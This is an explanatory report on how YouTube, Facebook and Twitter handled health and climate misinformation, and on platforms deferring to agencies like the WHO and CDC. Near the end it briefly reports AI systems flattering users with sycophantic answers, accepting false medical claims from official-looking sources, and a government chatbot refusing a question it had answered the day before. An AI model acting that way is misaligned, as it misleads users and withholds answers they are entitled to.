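A video that YouTube stops recommending can still spread through links on other sites. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, looked for YouTube links in 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from the four months before and after the announcement. They used the earlier months to predict how sharing would have continued, then checked whether actual sharing departed from that prediction, either in a sudden jump to a new level or in a gradual change in the trend.

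Links to the 6,752 videos on Faddoul's list fell by roughly 0.7% a day on both sites, while links to mainstream news videos increased. But links to videos from 80 channels that specialised in conspiracy theories did not fall on either site, and on Reddit they rose by about 16%.

The decline may partly reflect how researchers compiled the list. A video could get onto the list only if YouTube had recommended it often. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could qualify, so links to listed videos would have fallen even if people were sharing conspiracy videos as much as before. The collection from the 80 channels includes their videos whether or not YouTube recommended them, and it shows no decline.

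Buntain and colleagues suggest two explanations for the jump on Reddit. The channels may have started making milder videos to avoid demotion, or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with milder ones from the same channels. They couldn't test either explanation because YouTube doesn't disclose which videos it demotes, even to the people who made them. Links to mainstream news on Reddit also jumped, by about 10%, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to conspiracy theories.

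Another reason for caution is that Buntain and colleagues had posted a first version of the study in March 2020, with different videos and a different result.

| | First version (2020) | Published version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | 2,070 that were popular in three Reddit conspiracy communities | 6,752 from the classifier's list, and about 85,800 from 80 channels |
| Comparison group | Makeup videos | Mainstream news videos |
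| Jump in sharing on Twitter | About 27% | None |
| Jump in sharing on Reddit | None | About 16%, for the 80 channels only |

Both versions found an increase, but the first found it on Twitter and the published version, which used a different set of videos, found it on Reddit. The first set was small, and only 73% of a sample of 30 videos from it promoted a conspiracy theory, so the published version deserves more weight. Still, a real side effect of YouTube's change should depend less on the choice of videos. Both versions also found that links to politically extreme channels declined by about 0.3% a day, but they used the same videos and posts for this result, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

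Links also measure viewing only indirectly. The study of vaccine panels tracked views, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the recommendation change.

### Accounts with a viewing history

Unlike Faddoul's software, most regular viewers of conspiracy videos have a watch history. For *It is just a flu* (2020), Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues created Google accounts that differed only in their watch history. One account's history contained 100 popular pseudoscience videos, for instance, and another's contained 100 popular science videos. In December 2020, software used these accounts, and a browser with no account, to search for four subjects. It picked a random video from the results, then followed five randomly chosen recommendations in a row. It did this 50 times for each search term. A researcher checked every video that a classifier flagged as suspicious.

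| Where the videos appeared | Pseudoscience, no account | Pseudoscience, account with a pseudoscience history |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | 1.9% | 9.8% |
| Recommendations, COVID-19 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Recommendations, anti-vaccination | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Recommendations, anti-mask | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Recommendations, flat earth | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Search results, all four subjects | 9.8% | 10.9% |

Across the four subjects, pseudoscience made up 3.6% of the recommendations to the account with a pseudoscience history, three times the 1.2% for the browser with no account. On the home page, the account's share was five times as high as the browser's. Logged-out tests therefore understate how much pseudoscience YouTube recommends to the people most interested in it. Even so, more than nine in ten of the videos YouTube offered this account were not pseudoscience.

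Papadamou and colleagues had no measurements from before 2019, so they can't show whether YouTube's change had helped these viewers less than others. Faddoul and colleagues can't show this either, and they acknowledged that personalised recommendations might have changed at a different pace.

Search results contained more pseudoscience than recommendations did, as one would expect from a policy that did not change search. Searches about COVID-19 returned no pseudoscience, with or without a user history.

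Earlier and later studies allow a rough comparison over time for older conspiracy theories. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes an audit by Hussein and colleagues, which found that watching misinformation about subjects such as the moon landing could lead to more of it in YouTube's top five recommendations. Other researchers later repeated that audit in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022). By then, search results were much better on at least one subject, chemtrails. At the start of the later experiment, 66% of the results debunked the theory and 10% promoted it, whereas 19 of the 20 videos in Allgaier's earlier search for "chemtrails" were conspiracy videos. But recommendations about 11 September had become worse, even though YouTube had given false claims about the attacks as an example when it promised to recommend misleading videos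 less.

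## What did removing content and withdrawing advertising achieve?

YouTube's demotions left misleading videos online, where they could still earn money for their creators. Platforms could go further by withdrawing advertising, returning no results for a search, or deleting the content.

### Paid results and shared revenue

Advertising can support a false claim in two ways. An advertiser can pay to show people the claim, or a platform can give whoever made it a share of the revenue from adverts for something else.

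In the Baidu case, the student Wei Zexi found an unproven cancer treatment through the search engine's paid results. Better ranking can't prevent this, because advertisers can buy a place on the page regardless of the quality of their sites.

YouTube pays uploaders in its partner programme 55% of the net revenue from adverts on their videos. In February 2019 it stopped channels that promoted anti-vaccination content from running adverts, but videos promoting other medical falsehoods continued to earn money. BBC reporters searched YouTube in ten languages that year for *YouTube advertises big brands alongside fake cancer cure videos* and found more than 80 videos with health misinformation, mostly bogus cancer cures such as turmeric, baking soda and extreme fasting. Ten of the videos had over a million views each. According to Business Insider, 47 carried adverts, some for brands such as Samsung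 and Heinz, and YouTube seemed to overlook videos in other languages more often than those in English.

In 2021 Google banned adverts for material that contradicts the "well-established scientific consensus" on whether the climate is changing and why, and barred such material from earning advertising revenue. Someone who accepts that humans are warming the planet, but denies that this makes any disaster worse, doesn't clearly break the rule.

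Fact-checkers have tested the rule on YouTube three times. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes the first and third tests. *YouTube Lies* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes the second.

| Check | Videos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Science Feedback, December 2021 | 20 covered by the rule | 10 still earning money, 8 from adverts and 2 from merchandise |
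| Maldita.es, January to March 2026 | 20 earning money, all reported to YouTube | All still earning money more than a month later |
| Science Feedback and Maldita.es, published October 2026 | 163 earning money, all reported to YouTube | Fewer than 5% showed signs of losing adverts within 72 hours |

Only the 2021 check gives a rough idea of how often the rule fails. Science Feedback checked 36 videos in which its reviewers had already found climate misinformation. Sixteen fell outside Google's definition, and half of the other 20 were still making money. But the rule was only weeks old, so YouTube's enforcement may have improved later.

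In the two 2026 checks, the fact-checkers reported only videos that were earning money, which left out any that YouTube had already removed adverts from. The results show that YouTube hardly ever acted on a report, but they don't show that it never applied the rule. YouTube didn't answer any of the reports. Its reporting page lists only removal and age restriction as possible outcomes, so someone who reports a climate video can't find out from YouTube whether the video has lost its adverts.

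Some of the videos in Maldita.es' sample were also doubtful cases. One uploader denied that warming worsens hurricanes and floods, which is a claim about the effects of climate change, not its existence or causes. Other videos were clear violations, such as one that blamed climate change on "engineering weapons".

Many of the videos had YouTube's climate panel beneath them, which shows that its software had recognised the subject. Maldita.es argues that YouTube had therefore already identified them as likely violations, but the panel doesn't show that, because YouTube puts the same one under accurate climate videos. Half of the 20 channels were among the 50 most subscribed news and politics channels in Spain, so a few people could have checked them by hand.

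Even a well-enforced advertising rule might not reduce viewing much, because uploaders who sell their own products or collect donations don't depend on YouTube's payments. Traffic to anti-vaccination videos fell in early 2019, but YouTube changed several things at once, so the fall doesn't show whether withdrawing advertising reduced viewing.

### From blocked searches to banned claims

Pinterest responded bluntly to a data void by showing no results for some vaccine searches. This kept users from finding bad pages through those searches, but it also hid any good ones. That loss mattered less on Pinterest than it would have on Google, because few people would have relied on a site for sharing pictures as their main source of medical advice.

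YouTube continued to show results for vaccine searches but banned particular claims. In 2020 it worked with the WHO on a policy against COVID-19 misinformation, according to *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024). That October it extended the ban to claims about COVID-19 vaccines, such as that they would kill or sterilise people or implant microchips, but still allowed videos about "broad concerns", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Expands COVID Misinformation Policy To Ban Vaccine Conspiracies* (2020). No COVID-19 vaccine was yet in general use, so YouTube had, unusually, written a rule before most of the misleading videos existed.

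On 29 September 2021, NPR reported that YouTube was banning misinformation about all vaccines, which meant it could delete videos claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism. YouTube had added information panels to such videos in 2018 and withdrawn advertising from them in 2019.

YouTube began loosening its COVID-19 rules in 2023, when it announced the end of several of them. It gathered its medical rules into one policy, which at first still contained a long list of banned COVID-19 claims. In 2024 it ended its separate restrictions on COVID-19 content, according to FOX 29's *YouTube reversing bans on creators flagged for COVID and election misinformation*. Alphabet, which owns YouTube and Google, later said it would reinstate creators banned under YouTube's old COVID-19 and election rules. YouTube had removed several prominent conservative commentators under those rules, including Dan Bongino,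 who later became deputy director of the FBI.

The 2026 text of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* differs from an earlier version in several ways:

| | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines misinformation | Local health authorities or the WHO | Local health authorities |
| COVID-19 | Bans denial of the disease, promotion of ivermectin as a treatment, claims about 5G and many others | No separate rules |
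| Vaccine effectiveness | Bans claims that vaccines don't reduce transmission or infection | Bans claims that vaccines have no impact on preventing disease |
| Colloidal silver | On the list of banned remedies | Not on the list |
| Exceptions | Education, science, personal experience and others | The same, plus material in the public interest, such as campaign speeches |

The change on COVID-19 is smaller than it looks, because YouTube's general vaccine rules still cover COVID-19 vaccines wherever health authorities approve them. Those rules ban claims that any approved vaccine causes infertility, contains tracking devices or alters a person's genes. YouTube also still bans the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, claims that unapproved treatments are guaranteed to cure cancer, and advice to choose diet over chemotherapy. It warns that its lists are incomplete, so a video promoting colloidal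 silver may still be banned.

A first violation usually brings a warning, and an uploader who keeps violating the rules can lose the channel. Parents can describe their family's experience of vaccination, even if they blame a vaccine for an injury, provided they don't show a pattern of promoting misinformation. This exception protects ordinary people, but it also allows the kind of emotional testimony that Renée DiResta thought gave anti-vaccination campaigners their advantage.

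Enforcement of the cancer rule looks weak. For Maldita.es' *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026), fact-checkers tracked more than 1,000 YouTube channels fronted by AI-generated doctors. They reported one video from each of the 20 channels that promised to cure cancer. All 20 videos were still online 72 hours later, with 1.7 million views between them. About 45% of the channels were making money from YouTube.

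The promise of a cure was in the thumbnail, the picture people see before they click. The videos themselves mostly offered tips on diet and lowering the risk of cancer, so anyone who checked only the speech could have missed the violation, although Maldita.es had told YouTube about the thumbnails. The Maldita.es sample is small and three days is a short wait, but these were about the easiest cases a moderator could get, because no health authority has approved a treatment that makes all cancer disappear in a day.

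### Why climate denial stayed online

YouTube has no rule for removing climate denial as such. The wording of its advertising and medical policies suggests why it treats climate and vaccines differently. It withholds advertising from climate videos that contradict scientific consensus, but it removes medical videos only if they also pose a "serious risk of egregious harm". A viewer who drinks turpentine or refuses chemotherapy can come to harm within days, whereas one person's doubts about global warming do damage only through politics and over many years.

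Mistakes also do less harm under an advertising rule. If YouTube wrongly withdraws adverts from a video, people can still watch it and argue with it, which they couldn't do if the video were deleted. A company can therefore reasonably act on weaker grounds when only money is at stake, particularly its own. Advertisers probably matter as well, since brands have an interest in keeping their names away from climate denial and from claims that donkey's milk cures cancer, which the BBC also found.

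Platforms could still adopt a removal rule. TikTok prohibits denying climate change or misrepresenting its causes, and Maldita.es points out that false stories after a natural disaster can immediately threaten public safety. But TikTok's stricter rule seems to have made little difference in practice. When Science Feedback and Maldita.es reported 174 climate videos to TikTok for the October 2026 check, the company restricted only a small minority. In the cases the fact-checkers could trace, TikTok left the videos online but recommended them less, under its rule on conspiracy theories. The fact-checkers appealed 147 times, and TikTok changed none of its decisions.

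### COVID-19 searches in early 2023

Jung, Juneja and Mitra audited YouTube while its COVID-19 rules were still in force. Between 30 January and 9 February 2023, their software ran 48 searches from three cities in the United States and three in South Africa. It sorted the results in four ways and collected 915,440 of them, covering 10,139 different videos. The researchers labelled about 3,000 videos with the help of paid workers, then labelled most of the rest with a trained classifier that was right 85% of the time.

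Of the top-ten results, 31.55% supported COVID-19 misinformation, 36.03% opposed it, and the rest did neither. An ordinary person would have seen different shares, because the researchers built their list of searches largely from the tags and wording of videos that fact-checkers had already found misleading, so it included "plandemic" and "bill gates vaccine chip". These percentages are also averages across all four ways of sorting the results.

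To compare them, Jung and colleagues gave every page of results a score:

*score* = Σ *x*ᵣ(*n* − *r* + 1) / [*n*(*n* + 1)/2]

Here *n* is the number of results and *r* is a video's position on the page. The value *x*ᵣ is 1 if the video supports misinformation, −1 if it opposes it and 0 otherwise. The score runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to videos nearer the top. A page of ten with one video supporting misinformation and nine neutral ones scores 10/55, or 0.18, if that video is first and 0.02 if it is last.

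| Order of results | United States | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (the default) | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Number of views | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Upload date | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rating | 0.16 | 0.15 |

By default, even searches designed to find misinformation returned pages that leaned against it. When the software sorted results by newest or best-rated, the pages leaned toward it. Removal is especially weak against new videos, because moderators and detection software have had little time to find them. Under the default order, the gap between the two countries was very consistent but small, at 0.05 on a scale two points wide.

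Results also varied by subject. In the United States, searches about 5G scored −0.46 and searches about vaccine contents −0.30, while searches about biological weapons scored 0.45. YouTube's published list of banned COVID-19 claims included claims about 5G and vaccine ingredients but not biological weapons. The bans may partly explain the difference, although ranking alone could have produced the same pattern.

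An audit can record only videos that are still online. Jung and colleagues based their labels partly on YouTube's own COVID-19 policy, so many of the videos they labeled misleading probably broke YouTube's rules. But nobody outside the company can tell whether those were most of the videos that broke the rules or the few that moderators had missed.

### Vaccine videos from upload to removal

To see removals, researchers have to start tracking videos soon after they are posted. For *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content*, Tizzani and Mejova (2026) searched YouTube every day from November 2024 to May 2025 for English-language videos about vaccination posted the day before. They kept 7,213 that lasted between one minute and an hour, then checked each one daily for a week and weekly after that.

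The researchers used a language model to rate the stance of short transcript excerpts, then averaged the ratings for each video. Of the 6,074 videos in the final analysis, 1,414 were against vaccination. These drew far more attention than the others. A typical video strongly against vaccination had 1,065 views, compared with 135 for one strongly in favour.

Over the six months, 243 videos became unavailable at some point. YouTube's error messages gave these reasons:

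| Message | Videos |
|---|---|
| No longer available, no reason given | 116 |
| Made private by the uploader | 66 |
| YouTube had closed the account | 50 |
| Broke YouTube's rules or terms | 6 |
| Deleted by the uploader | 3 |
| Copyright claim | 1 |
| Uploader had closed the account | 1 |

Tizzani and Mejova report that YouTube took down about 2% of the videos. That figure includes the unexplained disappearances in the first row, which they attribute to the company. The messages confirm that YouTube was responsible in only 57 cases, or 0.8%, including the copyright claim. The accounts it closed had posted videos on every side of the question, and some looked like spam. YouTube gave rule-breaking as the reason for removing only six videos, all of which opposed vaccination.

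Six is few beside 1,414, but most of those 1,414 videos may have been within the rules. YouTube bans specific false claims about vaccines, not opposition to them. A video against compulsory vaccination could count as anti-vaccination in the study without containing a single banned claim. The same objection applies to the same researchers' earlier three-month study, *Vaccine Hesitancy on YouTube* (Mejova and Tizzani, 2025). They compared the 2.7% of videos that were no longer available with the 20.8% that were hesitant about vaccines, and inferred a lack of moderation. To measure enforcement, someone would have to check each video against YouTube's policy. The study also missed anything that YouTube deleted within hours of upload, before the daily search could find it.

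The timing of the removals is more damaging to YouTube. Half of the videos that disappeared did so within 14.4 days of upload, and videos strongly against vaccination typically reached 90% of their views by day 18. Tizzani and Mejova conclude that moderation comes after engagement has peaked. That is slightly too strong for the median video, which disappeared before day 18, and the 14.4-day figure includes videos that uploaders withdrew themselves. But videos gain views fastest at the start, so one deleted after two weeks has probably reached most of the people it would ever reach.

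### Removals on Facebook and Twitter

Deleting a video or post is useful only if its audience doesn't move to another one. The best evidence comes from social media. Facebook announced on 3 December 2020 that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the rule to vaccines in general. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 206 anti-vaccine and 110 pro-vaccine pages and groups from a year before the change until February 2022. By then, 65 of the anti-vaccine and 15 of the pro-vaccine ones were gone.

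The researchers used the first year to predict what would have happened without the new rules, then compared the prediction with actual posts and engagement (shares, comments, likes and other reactions).

| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% | −27% (could be chance) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −68% | +33% |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% | −22% |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% (could be chance) | +9% (could be chance) |

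Facebook cut the number of anti-vaccine posts by half on pages and by two-thirds in groups, but engagement didn't fall with it. People seem to have engaged more with the remaining posts, and Facebook's software shows posts with more engagement to more users.

Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's design. Anti-vaccine pages linked to one another and ran discussion groups, so a follower who lost one page could still reach the same material in several ways. Users could also leave Facebook for less moderated sites such as BitChute and Rumble, and the share of posts linking to such sites roughly tripled.

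These results don't show that removal was useless. The estimate for engagement on anti-vaccine pages is compatible with anything from a 72% fall to a 90% rise. The prediction was also based on data from the year before COVID-19 vaccines became widely available. Interest in vaccines was bound to grow in 2021, and anti-vaccine engagement might have grown more without the removals. The pro-vaccine pages and groups are meant to account for this growing interest. The rise in anti-vaccine groups was not reliably larger than the change in pro-vaccine ones, but there were only eight pro-vaccine groups to compare.

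Members of the same team found a similar problem on Twitter (now X) when they analysed more than 400 million tweets for *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). Twitter started removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and from March 2021 suspended accounts that kept posting it. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics then produced a smaller share of the tweets about vaccines. But other sceptical communities grew, and the combined share of tweets in the sample from all such communities rose from about 25% before the rules to about 60%. Their tweets were also retweeted more, from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200.

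Judged only by the famous accounts, the policy would have looked like a success. The researchers do not claim that it caused the growth elsewhere, since the vaccine rollout and the attack on the US Capitol happened in the same months. They also cite an earlier study in which misinformation fell after Twitter removed 70,000 accounts in January 2021. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on 23 November 2022, but the data end less than four weeks later, too soon to show how much worse things might have been without the rules.

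## What happened when the trusted authority was wrong or changed its position?

A platform that removes false claims about vaccines needs somebody to decide which claims are false. Facebook and YouTube mostly left that to health agencies. YouTube's panels also linked to the WHO, and Google's rankings favoured sites like the CDC's. With all these measures, the companies relied on a named authority to be right.

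### The case for deference

Search companies can't assess the evidence on every remedy themselves. Danny Sullivan admitted that Google's software could not judge accuracy. Medical bodies have the expertise, and their record is usually much better than that of the websites competing with them. For example, Joseph Mercola eventually reversed his position on the vitamin K injection, while the American Academy of Pediatrics did not.

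A public standard also lets outsiders check a platform's decisions, which they can't do when those decisions depend on Google's ranking signals. An uploader can look up the WHO's advice before posting a video, and a researcher can compare the advice with what the platform removed.

These are good reasons to make an agency's position the default, but weaker reasons to delete whatever contradicts it. If Google ranks an agency first and the agency turns out to be wrong, readers can still find its critics further down the page, whereas deletion removes criticism that might have exposed the mistake.

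### Masks

On 2 April 2020, YouTube extended advertising revenue on COVID-19 videos to all eligible uploaders and advised them to check their facts with bodies such as the WHO, the CDC and Britain's National Health Service. The next day, the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings in public. The WHO still advised masks for health workers but not for healthy members of the public. An uploader who followed YouTube's advice could get conflicting answers about masks from the CDC and the WHO.

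Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, explained the company's removal rules on CNN's *Reliable Sources* on 19 April 2020. She gave claims that vitamin C or turmeric cures COVID-19 as examples of banned content, then extended the ban to "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations", as quoted in Fox News' *YouTube removing content that goes 'against World Health Organization recommendations,' CEO says*. Taken literally, the ban covered a video that repeated the CDC's advice on masks.

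YouTube may never have applied the rule that way. Tubefilter (2020) said it covered the WHO's recommendations on social distancing. In a letter to Congressman Adam Schiff that May, YouTube (2020) said it had removed most of the offending videos under an existing ban on dangerous remedies. It also removed videos blaming COVID-19 symptoms on 5G towers. In the letter, YouTube mentioned the WHO only as a source for its panels, which had by then appeared 20 billion times.

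In June 2020 the WHO changed its advice and encouraged the public to wear fabric masks where the virus was spreading and people couldn't keep their distance. Its earlier position looks like a mistake, or at least excessive caution, since the CDC had reached a different conclusion two months before. But there was little direct evidence on masks in everyday settings, and the WHO was also worried about a shortage of medical masks for hospitals.

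That second concern shows a problem with Wojcicki's rule. Officials weigh evidence against supplies, costs and what people will put up with, so somebody can contradict their advice without saying anything false. "Turmeric cures COVID-19" is false whatever the WHO recommends, but "Healthy people should wear masks" was a reasonable opinion in April 2020, and the WHO adopted much of it within seven weeks.

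Platforms later enforced the opposite view. In February 2021, Facebook banned claims that masks don't prevent the spread of COVID-19, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. That April, YouTube removed a recorded discussion in which four scientists gave Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, their opinions on masks and lockdowns. The removal led to a public dispute, which PolitiFact examined. Three of the scientists were the main writers of the Great Barrington Declaration, which argued that most people should resume normal life while only the most vulnerable took precautions.

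Many scientists thought the declaration was dangerous, and they may well have been right. But the choice between lockdown policies depends partly on values, and Floridians had good reason to want to know what advice their governor was getting. One of the four, Jay Bhattacharya, later became director of the US National Institutes of Health. A platform that defers to whoever holds office would have treated him as a source of misinformation in 2021 and as an authority a few years later.

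### The man-made virus

The February 2021 list also banned claims that the virus was man-made or manufactured. Facebook lifted that ban on 26 May, about 15 weeks later. It cited "ongoing investigations into the origin" and consultation with public health experts, according to AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021).

AFP described the old rule as a ban on suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory. That is broader than Facebook's wording, which covered claims that the virus was man-made, because a natural virus can also leak from a laboratory. AP (2021) came closer, describing the banned claim as the virus having been created in a Chinese laboratory. If two news agencies described the rule differently, ordinary users can't have known exactly what it banned, and moderators may not have either.

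The reversal showed that Facebook had treated an unlikely claim as a false one, not that the virus was man-made. The reason it gave for lifting the ban had also applied when it introduced the ban, because a WHO team was in Wuhan that week to study the virus's origin. The main change by May was growing political pressure to investigate.

This failure differed from the one over masks. Facebook's rule would have been a bad one even if no agency had been wrong, because the evidence was still coming in and a ban left no way to say that a claim was probably false. Leaving the posts up would also have done less harm than leaving up a fake cure, which weakened Google's reason for filtering lab-leak predictions from autocomplete.

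In July 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, asked its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts and civic leaders, to review whether it still needed to police COVID-19 claims so thoroughly, according to Fortune (2022). Meta pointed out that life was returning to normal in many countries with high vaccination rates, but not everywhere. The question was sensible, but it came 17 months after Facebook had widened the ban.

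### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years, platforms had treated the CDC as the reliable source for answering claims that vaccines cause autism. Its website stated that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" (quoted in CIDRAP News, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). On 19 November 2025, the agency replaced that statement with one calling "vaccines do not cause autism" a claim not based on evidence, arguing that research had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. The agency also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link (Fitch, 2025, *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism*).

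The cautious-sounding new wording sets a standard that no claim of harmlessness could meet, not even the claim that carrots don't cause autism. Studies can show that an effect is absent or too small to detect, but no number of them can rule out every possible effect.

Good Morning America noted that the page now reflected earlier claims by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department oversees the CDC. A department spokesperson called the new text "gold standard, evidence-based science". The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. According to a note, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee.

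Medical bodies objected almost at once. The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID, 2025) called the new statement "a blatant falsehood". The American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 studies covering 5.6 million people. Groups representing doctors, public health workers, and autistic people and their families wrote in AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) that researchers had studied the claim for over 25 years and all reached the same conclusion.

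An agency is entitled to change its mind, but the CDC's change departed from the evidence. The health department announced a "comprehensive assessment" of the causes of autism along with the new text, so it changed the conclusion before doing the research. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that nine months later, that research had still produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. The CDC was also moving away from other expert bodies. A WHO review in 2025, which *Media Monitor* (2026) mentions, again found that vaccines do not cause autism. By contrast, when the WHO changed its advice on masks, it moved towards a position that the CDC and others already held.

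### Search and assistants after the change

The new page put Google's rules in conflict. Google's ranking had favoured established medical sources such as the CDC, while its policy is that featured snippets shouldn't contradict expert consensus. A snippet from the CDC's new text would have come from a trusted site but broken the policy. Software that copied the heading would have given the correct answer, but only because an agreement with a senator had kept the heading on the page. There seems to be no published audit of what Google showed.

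YouTube's medical policy now defers only to local health authorities, but it still bans the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. In the United States, the relevant authority is the CDC, which now says that studies haven't ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. The ban is still correct, but YouTube can no longer cite the CDC to justify it.

ChatGPT seems to have kept the older position. Before the change, GPT-4 had answered that no credible evidence linked vaccines to autism, according to Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*. In October 2026, staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre asked ChatGPT questions about the measles vaccine. ChatGPT cited the CDC for the recommended two doses, but still answered that the best evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause autism (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). This informal test covered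 only one assistant and not every infant vaccine, but it suggests that ChatGPT doesn't simply repeat the CDC's current website.

Zeke Emanuel, a bioethicist at the same university, offers a likely explanation in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026). He argues that AI systems draw on the medical literature as a whole, so their answers amount to medical expertise. One rewritten page has little influence compared with decades of research papers. The same inertia would be a disadvantage when an agency changes its advice for good reasons, as the WHO did on masks, but most of the older material still supports the previous advice.

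Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, use vaccines and autism as a test. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism, and counts the answer as a failure if the model calls the science "complex and still debated" without stating the consensus. The CDC's page would do badly by that standard.

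AI models can give too much weight to a source that looks official. In tests, 20 models accepted false medical claims more often from realistic hospital discharge notes than from social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

The US government launched an assistant, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". Gounder, a doctor, points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies under Kennedy's control, including the CDC. Gounder asked it 37 questions and found both correct and incorrect answers.

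The assistant answered that recent warming comes largely from human emissions, although President Trump has called climate change a hoax. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) quotes the answer, which referred to federal climate pages. So an assistant of this kind can contradict the president as long as nobody has rewritten the pages it uses. Its answers can also change without new evidence. On its first day, it answered that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, but by the next day it refused to answer the question. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings.

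### Trust after a reversal

The best available figures on public opinion come from an April 2025 poll by KFF, a health research organisation. In that poll, 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the CDC's new wording could make people more uncertain. That is plausible, because people with weak opinions are the easiest to persuade, but the poll was taken before the change and can't show that it happened.

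KFF also monitored social media and found that when official guidance changes, some users present the change as proof that the earlier statements were "lies". Any reversal, even a justified one, would carry this risk. Agencies and platforms therefore have a reason to say from the start how sure they are, but they should still correct their mistakes.

*Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that by August 2026 many American paediatricians said they could no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and some were producing their own. A panel that still sent parents to the CDC would be recommending a source their own doctor might warn them about.

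### Other ways to set the standard

The simplest alternative is to rely on several bodies that don't answer to the same government. After the CDC's change, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN, 2025) directed its members to five, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the vaccine centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. A platform that consulted such a list would have noticed immediately that the other bodies disagreed with the CDC. In April 2020, comparing the WHO with the CDC would have shown that masks were an open question and that YouTube shouldn't remove videos for taking either side. The method would have helped less with the origin of the virus, because most health bodies had no evidence of their own and could only repeat others' findings. Somebody also has to choose the list, and a government that wanted a different answer could set up its own bodies.

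Systematic reviews, such as the Cochrane reviews that Pogacar and colleagues used to mark their students' answers, are harder for outside interests to control. They state which studies they include and why, so readers can check them, and a new minister can't rewrite one that is already published. They are well suited to the question of whether vaccines cause autism, because researchers have decades of studies to pool. But they are too slow for the first months of an epidemic, and they can't settle where a particular virus came from.

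It would have been better to state a level of confidence on questions like that. "Scientists think this unlikely, and investigations continue" would have been accurate in February 2021 and needed no retraction in May. But the same kind of language can also mislead, as it does on the CDC's page, which expresses far more doubt than the evidence supports. A statement of confidence is therefore much more useful if it includes the number, size and results of the studies behind it.

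Platforms could also put a date on each rule and review it publicly. YouTube was already reviewing its rules, and Wojcicki told CNN in April 2020 that it had updated its COVID-19 policy "numerous times", but uploaders could not know when the next change would come. If Facebook had set its ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made to expire after two months, it would have had to justify renewing the ban while investigators were still at work. When a rule lapses because the agency behind it was wrong, the platform should also restore the posts it removed.

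However, a review does harm if the platform only checks the agency's website that day. That way, YouTube could have dropped its ban on the MMR claim on 20 November 2025. The reviewer has to ask what new evidence came with the change and whether other bodies accept it. This takes some of the scientific judgement that platforms had hoped to avoid by deferring to an agency, but much less than assessing the vaccine studies directly.

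## Which search practices reappear in the rules for AI assistants?

The companies that make AI assistants have also had to decide how far their products should follow official bodies on science. Google has published rules for Gemini, OpenAI for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude, and xAI has released some of the instructions it gives to Grok. Many of these rules resemble search practices of the 2010s, but that doesn't show they were copied, since companies with the same problem often come up with the same solution.

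The best evidence that an AI assistant's rules took a practice from search is a shared system, in which the same people or software judge both search results and AI answers. Shared wording is also good evidence, because a company that reuses the text of an old search rule has probably kept the reasoning behind it. Without either of these, a similarity isn't enough to show that the practice came from search.

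### What the four companies ask for

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* is a short list of things Gemini should not produce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is much longer and pairs each principle with sample answers, some marked as violations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, and Anthropic uses the text in training. xAI's instructions are system prompts, which the software adds to a conversation before the user's first message. xAI publishes a collection of them, but the February 2026 prompt in the table comes from a copy on an outside website, elifuzz (2026), and may not match what Grok was using.

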